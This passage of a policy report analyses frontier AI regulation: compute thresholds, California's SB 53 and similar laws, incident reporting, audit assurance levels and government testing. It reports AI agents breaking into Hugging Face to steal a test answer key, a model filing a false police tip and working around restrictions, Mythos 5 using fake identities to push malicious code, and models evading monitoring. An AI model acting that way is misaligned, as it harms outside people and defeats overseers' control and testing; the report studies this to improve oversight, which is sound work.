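A slower rate means that a threshold covers equivalents of models well above it for longer, but equivalents of models that start right at the threshold still fall below it almost at once. At a rate of 1.9-fold a year, the European threshold would also still cover a match for Thornbury's model after three years.

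None of these rates deserves much trust. Patel and Han's largest runs were ten million times smaller than 10^26 and left out reinforcement learning, and Ho calls the evidence for his figure "pretty shoddy". There are two reasons to doubt the slower rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a far higher rate by considering only the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, which is the model most likely to fall below a threshold. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could account for some of that, so the figure isn't a rate of efficiency gains, but it makes old averages a poor guide.

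According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, a pace that takes a developer from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, while missing copies of the original ones made with less computation. That may be acceptable if the rule is meant to watch the newest and least understood systems, which will probably still be above the threshold, but not if it is meant to control a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

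Someone therefore needs the power to change the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update its threshold without full parliamentary approval. California's Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the legislature, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

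### Modified models, agents and open weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California adds this computation to the original run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing its own training into stages. The treatment of fine-tuning by a second company is less clear. New York defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a startup making small changes to somebody else's frontier model isn't a frontier developer. That would spare startups from the rule, but small changes can also remove a model's safeguards. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for this case. According to an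 analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

Distillation is a bigger loophole. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. At that ratio, a model trained with 10^26 operations could be distilled with 3 × 10^24, though the ratio may not hold for today's much larger models. New York's original act covered distilled versions of frontier models if the distilled version cost more than $5 million in computing, but the amended text has no such clause.

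Many models give better answers when they can work on a question for longer, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute-threshold regimes it surveyed attaches any duty to the computation a model does while in use. Training totals can also mislead about a model's capability, even when a law counts every stage of training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A capability test is a better measure, provided the testers let the model work for as long as a determined user would.

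A company can also combine several models, or many copies of one, into an agent system that may be able to do things no single model can. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only builds on other developers' models isn't a frontier developer in New York. If every component is below 10^26, the law covers nobody involved. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI to include systems as well as models for similar reasons. They note that a developer can change how copies of a model work together without changing the model, and they want outside parties to use automated tests that detect such changes.

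Open-weight models don't need special treatment under a computation threshold. New York's definition of "deploy" includes letting others copy and modify a model, so the act covers open releases above 10^26 operations. For the federal review, the June order refers simply to "AI models", but Gao reports that the framework discussed at the White House on August 4 covers only closed models and that officials told companies they wouldn't test open-weight ones for now.

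Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models increase competition and help defenders secure their systems. This is a good argument against banning open releases, but a weak one against examining the models first. Since nobody can recall published weights, review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Exempting open models also lets a developer avoid review by publishing the weights.

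### Covering too much or too little

A rule that covers too much hurts small developers first. Brundage and colleagues warn that startups unable to manage even a basic audit might give up on launching a product. New York exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Overly broad rules also strain regulators, because an office that can read a handful of reports carefully will skim them when there are 200 and may miss the most important one.

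The harm from covering too few developers or models is harder to see, because nobody files a report on a model outside the rule. It can also be permanent if the missed model is open-weight.

How many models a rule should cover depends on what it demands. A short public report takes a developer little work, so a disclosure rule can reasonably cover many harmless models. Refusing a company permission to train can set it back a year, so an approval rule must distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones much more accurately. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* use separate thresholds for this or a similar reason, with licensing or monitoring from 10^25 operations and a ban from 10^27. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting expert officials grant quick exemptions, which would help with harmless models above a threshold but not with dangerous ones below it.

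For those, a rule needs a second trigger based on capability. *Beyond Training* regards computation as a useful first screen. *Certified Safe* uses it to decide which projects enter its approval process, but lists the possible failure of the computation threshold among its five main challenges. A law could apply to any model that crosses either threshold. If a model crosses only the capability threshold, the authority could still block its release but not its training.

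## Writing and checking a duty to disclose

A law that covers the right developers still has to specify what they must disclose, to whom and by when. California's SB 53 is the best model to study because, of the three state laws, only it is already in force. It follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims. Much more of the law's text covers the companies' own practices than the government's checks.

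### What SB 53 makes public

The main public document is the safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer must also comply with its framework, so a company that ignores its own safety rules now breaks the law.

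For each subject, though, the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" it. The law sets no minimum level of safety. A company could probably satisfy the clause on outside assessors by explaining why it seldom uses them. It can also change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser rule and publish the justification three weeks later.

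The second public document is the transparency report that accompanies each release. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, but only large developers must include the risk summaries. A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report, so for companies that already published good system cards, the law's main effect is that they can no longer stop publishing them.

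Developers may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But the law doesn't require anyone to review the redactions, and the state doesn't automatically receive the full version.

### What the state learns in confidence

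Large developers send confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office. Kwon and Casper point out that the office gets the summaries without the underlying test data, and that the law doesn't define which changes to a model require an update between reports. An early version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but according to an analysis for the California Legislature, a late amendment made them confidential.

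All frontier developers, large or not, must also report any "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
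3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

The first three kinds apply only once someone has been harmed or property losses are enormous. Only the fourth can cover a warning sign, and it has several conditions.

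The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports. Its first annual summary, with anonymized and combined figures, is due on January 1, 2027. Until then, the public has no official count of the incidents developers reported in the law's first year.

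### Penalties and whistleblowers

The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The late amendments that made internal assessments confidential also cut this maximum from $10 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is trivial. Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under this clause, although they too must publish basic reports and report incidents.

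With fines this small and no inspections, enforcement depends heavily on employees who speak up. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

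The definition leaves out most of a company's workforce. Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility, including one that removed contractors. Suppose a product engineer at the invented developer Thornbury notices that the model is switching off its logs. California's general whistleblower statute still covers her if she reports a breach of SB 53, but she may have no protection if what she saw is dangerous and lawful, because safety isn't part of her job. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone for talking to a journalist.

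### New York, Illinois and the European code

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, including the four kinds of incident. The European Union instead has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, approved in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models.

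| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | To the EU's AI Office |
| Report at release | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries | Detailed report to the AI Office |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary to the emergency office, by default every three months | Confidential summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, by default every three months | Confidential summary to the emergency agency, by default every three months | Mainly through the framework |
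| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
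| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

New York's changes mostly help the regulator. The deadline in the New York State Senate's text runs from the moment a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. A large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. This requirement falls short of a licence because the text gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete filing. The text lets the office add reporting requirements by regulation, a power that California's office lacks. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE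 Act)* notes that the final act dropped the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

Illinois's governor signed the third state law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the only one of the three that makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also protects covered employees who go to the state agency that handles incident reports. California's list of whom employees can go to with equivalent protection omits its own emergency office. As in New York, private citizens can't sue over violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

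All three state laws let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if the state accepts it as equivalent or stricter. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that Illinois's version covers more than incident reporting, but the federal rule must also match its audit requirements.

The EU code gives the regulator more information than California does, but it gives the public less. Developers send a detailed report to the AI Office when they release a model, while California requires summaries. The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Kwon and Casper see a weakness in the rules on updates, because the developer itself decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

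Despite these differences, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer could probably write one good framework and use most of it everywhere.

### The first year of SB 53

Two parts of the law were tested in the first year, a company's duty to follow its own framework and its duty to report incidents, and neither worked well.

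In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the company's framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such models. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

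Outsiders could make the accusation only because one public document contained the promise and another described what the company had done. That part of the law worked, but OpenAI had written the rule and also gave the authoritative reading when its meaning was questioned. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exemption doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework, but a vague framework makes such a failure very hard to prove.

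The incident rules faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI about the attack. According to their letter, an agent spent several days inside another company's systems trying to steal an answer key so it could cheat on its own safety test. The letter cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions by the agent.

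Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recounts that California decided the attack was not a reportable incident. The decision is understandable given the law's text. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggested a billion dollars in damage. That leaves the fourth definition, which covers only a model's deception of its own developer, so breaking into another company doesn't qualify by itself. The European code might have covered the attack, since it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category.

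People learned of the break-in anyway because OpenAI disclosed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts days later. Voluntary disclosure worked better here than the legal duty, which is encouraging about these companies but also points to a serious flaw in the definition.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then called for a stronger version of it. An expert told Fortune that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Even if it would, the proposal could still fix a real gap.

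*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is the fullest assessment of SB 53 so far. They describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later laws and call it a "critical first step". They also write that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the system of outside evaluation. Several choices remain open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, so the group knows the subject well but isn't entirely disinterested.

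They say the approach lets government bodies verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) disagrees, arguing that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports the critics on this point, since it lets the state receive documents and go to court but creates no inspections or audits.

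On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced AB 1. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary in favor of the bill, says AB 1 "brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been". But a draft bill in Congress, described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), would override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could include AB 1.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

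A smaller case shows in detail how the definition works. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune and other outlets reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

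Whether Anthropic had to report this under SB 53 depends first on whether it trained Haiku 4.5 with more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders can't tell, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models and the company doesn't publish its training computation. If the model falls below the threshold, the law encourages a report but doesn't require one.

Suppose it is above the threshold. The first three definitions still don't apply, because nobody stole the weights, nobody got hurt, and the message didn't cause a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires deception of the developer, and the false tip deceived the police, or would have. Anthropic found that in most of its cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which is closer to subverting controls. But a model that openly tries another route hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. Even if it had, the state would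 need to show that the behavior demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that a habit of getting around restrictions does, even if each case is trivial, but that argument would be hard to win in a case about a false tip.

So the tip was probably not reportable in California, or in New York or Illinois, which use the same definitions. The shorter deadlines in those two states would not have helped the police either. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident, and the other two states give it 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe there was one. A developer that takes two months to notice an incident is therefore still on time if it then reports promptly. None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the affected outsider, in this case the police department.

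A legislature that wants to hear about such cases could define incidents by what the model did instead of by how much harm followed. For example, whenever a developer's model acts on somebody else's computer system without permission, the developer might have to report it and notify the system's owner. The law could also set a maximum time for reviewing the logs of tests with live internet access, so that slow detection would itself be a violation. The drawback is that agents visit huge numbers of websites, so an office could receive hundreds of reports about junk messages and overlook another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. To reduce this risk, the law could let developers report minor cases in a monthly batch and keep the 72-hour deadline for break-ins.

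### Objections and replies

The most basic complaint about a duty to disclose is that it lets a developer publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model the same day. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) replies that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can track. Disclosure also alerts people who have the power to act. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, attorneys general demanded answers and OpenAI itself asked for a tougher law. These responses were fast for politics, but they took weeks or months, which is slow when a model is already running. This defense of disclosure is therefore convincing for risks that build up gradually, but weak when a single release could do irreversible damage.

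Companies may also fill their reports with boilerplate, standard phrases that commit them to nothing. SB 53 rewards this, because a developer that promises a particular safeguard risks a penalty if it fails to deliver, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" risks very little. New York's requirement to describe practices in detail should help, especially if the state's office uses its power to add requirements. A regulator could ask for the name of each test, the score that triggers a safeguard and the job title of the person who decides. Comparing several companies' frameworks would also expose the emptiest ones, and the comparison is easier when they all have to cover the same ten subjects.

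Companies worry that disclosure will leak their secrets. The state laws address this by allowing redactions and exempting incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. A state office holding confidential reports is still a tempting target for spies, but the reports are summaries and contain neither model weights nor training code. Unchecked redaction is the more likely problem, because a company can use it to hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. Illinois has the best solution so far because its auditors will see the unredacted documents.

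The last objection is constitutional. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires companies to disclose plain facts about a product, but stricter when it requires opinions. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of two state laws on these grounds. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they treat categories such as hate speech, and the law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. A developer could argue that requiring a summary of catastrophic risk likewise forces it to publish an opinion.

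California could answer that those laws drew companies into judging other people's speech, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to describe tests of its own product and lets it choose its own thresholds and wording. It is hard to predict which argument would win. The requirements to publish the release date and the supported languages would probably survive a challenge, and the requirement to publish risk summaries is the most vulnerable. Legislators can reduce the legal risk by requiring a company to report which tests it ran, who ran them and what the scores were, instead of how risky it believes the model is. SB 53 also has a severability clause, so the incident reports and whistleblower protections could survive if a court struck down the risk summaries.

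## Bringing in outside testers and auditors

California's and New York's disclosure laws require developers to disclose their own accounts of their safety work, but not to hire anyone to check them. Outsiders can check by testing a model, auditing a company or certifying that something meets a standard. Each job requires different access, and a good result means something different in each.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

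Testing a model means giving it tasks and recording what it does. At a minimum, the tester needs to be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs (black-box access), with higher usage limits than an ordinary customer gets. To learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed, the tester also needs a version without them.

A test result describes a model under the conditions of the test. If an agent completes 300 test tasks without breaking its rules, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate of violations is below about 1%. That holds only for similar tasks, and only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An agent given 10,000 such tasks a day could still break its rules nearly 100 times a day.

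An auditor needs to see internal risk assessments, incident reports and records of how the company used its computing power. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because accurate findings about one part can give a misleading picture of the rest. For example, the public chatbot may have good controls while an internal model has much wider permissions, or the company may defend its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. A good audit result means that the company does what it claims in the areas the auditor examined.

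A certifier compares a product or company with a fixed list of requirements and needs only the evidence the list calls for. The certificate means the company met those requirements on the day of the assessment. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new example that pairs SOC 2, a long-established examination of a company's security controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This pairing could help a business choose an agent to buy. Frontier safety is harder to certify. Brundage and colleagues found no widely accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against.

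### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. A higher level doesn't mean a safer company, since an auditor can conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The dates and costs in the table are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

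| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through black-box access, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | Nearly everything the company states | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; computing records; safety cases; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
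| AAL-3, high | The full internals of every model; any decision or document; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

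An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks. It can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2, auditors work for months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's own tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, and ask staff how the company really makes decisions. This can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but probably not a secret training run.

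An AAL-3 audit lasts for years and would catch most concealment. Someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. AAL-4 assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat, and its methods come partly from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may one day be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The reasons are mostly practical: AAL-1 audits already existed, and AAL-2 mainly needed standard methods and better ways to protect company secrets. The higher levels need technology that doesn't yet work at scale, such as proof of what a company's chips have been computing. The paper also argues that the price of an audit should reflect the harm a wrong conclusion could do. Cost is a poor reason for a leading developer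 to stop at AAL-1, because a $1 million audit is tiny compared with its revenue.

Neither recommended level can reliably detect deliberate deception, which is what people who distrust AI companies worry about most. But an AAL-2 audit has a decent chance of finding faults like the unmonitored training runs and failed shutdown that, by OpenAI's own account, caused its troubles in 2026. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them, but they also list what each level would miss, which sellers of audits don't usually do.

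### One safety claim at two levels

Suppose Thornbury, the invented developer from earlier sections, claims that its monitor catches at least 95% of its model's attempts to switch off logging during internal use.

In a three-week AAL-1 audit, the auditors get access to the model and the monitor and write tasks that give the model an incentive to disable logging. The model tries 400 times, and the monitor catches 388 attempts (97%). The auditors also read Thornbury's description of its monitoring and interview the head of the safety team. They report finding no evidence against the claim. They take Thornbury's word that employees use this version of the model and that the monitor covers all internal work.

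An AAL-2 audit takes four months. The auditors confirm that the version they tested matches the one employees use, and they repeat some of Thornbury's own tests. Then they compare the computing records with the monitor's logs and discover that a fifth of the model's internal work runs on a research cluster without the monitor. The decision records show that a manager approved the exemption in June to save time. If the model tries to disable its logs equally often everywhere, the monitor catches

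0.8 × 97% ≈ 78%

of attempts, and Thornbury's claim is false, although the AAL-1 auditors measured the monitor correctly.

The AAL-2 auditors would still miss a second cluster that Thornbury had left out of its computing records. Finding it would require the continuous computing accounts of AAL-3.

### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump in which they promised outside audits. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the terms. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same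 controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they would put the controls in place. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by that date.

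The safety accord between the White House and major AI developers has no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced any way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

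Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on December 31, receive the report two years later and still have kept its promise. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the companies are required to have standards for them to audit against.

Desai criticises the accord for not defining who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, an assessment firm that would benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right that two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. An AAL-1 audit would satisfy the reported terms, and a less thorough one might too. Under those terms, the findings go to the company's own board, with no mention of the public.

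The accord acknowledges that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, though he didn't say who would sit on it.

### Government testers

Governments also test models themselves. The best-known tester is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British science ministry. According to Brundage and colleagues, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources. Both belong to an international network, founded in 2024, whose members run some tests together.

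A government tester doesn't depend on fees from the companies, and it can draw on its country's security experts. Developers also give AISI unusual access by letting it switch off filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. AISI publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers do, whereas the Trump administration has reportedly told American evaluators to stop publishing what they learn about models' abilities.

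But government testers still depend on the companies for access. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI can't block a release, and the American government formally can't either under its voluntary pre-release review, as Tech Times explained in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

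### What the UK test of July 2026 revealed

An AISI test in July 2026 shows that outside testing can reveal a lot but can also go badly wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

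Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. A test that recorded only whether the model solved the challenge would have missed these actions.

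Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of 35, or 3%. Neither is a good estimate of how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because developers don't offer them to the public in the configurations that AISI tested. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

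AISI also made mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access and hadn't reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were sound. The behavior began on July 25, but AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise, and its general security system didn't raise the alarm until July 28. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

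Outside testers therefore need outside checks too. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. By October, AISI (2026) had done extensive work on the security and monitoring of its tests.

The institute's researchers also tried to find out why the model had done it by recreating the exercise in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

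Good behavior in a test is also hard to interpret. Newer models did better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. If awareness is the reason, passing a test reveals little about how a model will behave in actual use.

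Testing by private contractors carries similar risks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from, or while working with, a third party's test environment, and had then got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found these incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside reviewer, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

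### How audits fail

Audits have failed in other industries, often because the audited company chose and paid the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recall that financial auditing turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. Fixing the fee in advance doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract or early access to the next model. A common safeguard in finance is to treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. This would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each one.

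Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, and would make people wait before moving between companies and auditors. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to stop companies paying their auditors directly. The money could come from insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers want accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but insurance suits everyday failures better than the very uncertain dangers of developing new frontier models. A levy looks more promising for those dangers, especially if a regulator also assigns the auditors. There is little evidence yet on how well any of these options works. The accord leaves the hiring to the companies, so auditors would still depend on them for work.

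An honest audit can mislead if the auditor's access is too narrow. Most outside evaluators of frontier models get only black-box access, and a developer can agree to an audit that leaves out its biggest risks. Desai warns that customers may then mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Audit reports should state what the auditor didn't examine and why. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

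Companies have good reason to fear leaks, and auditors can reduce the risk by working at the company's offices on monitored computers. A more ambitious method is to test the model inside protected hardware, which hides the weights from the auditors and the tests from the company. The tests need to stay private because a company that sees the questions can train its next model on them. Anthropic and AISI have tried this method, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

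Audit findings also become outdated. A developer can change a model's instructions, tools or filters in an afternoon, so customers may be using a different version by the time auditors finish months of work on one. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking more often where things change faster. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, look again after every release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for everything that changes daily. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer held. The field hasn't agreed on how big a change must be before a finding lapses.

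There aren't enough auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Conventional security auditors are plentiful, but few of them know how to test whether a model is deceiving its developer. If a law required thorough audits of every developer tomorrow, much of the work would be hasty or superficial. Large accounting firms could lead audits and hire specialists for the technical parts, and short courses could prepare many university researchers for limited roles.

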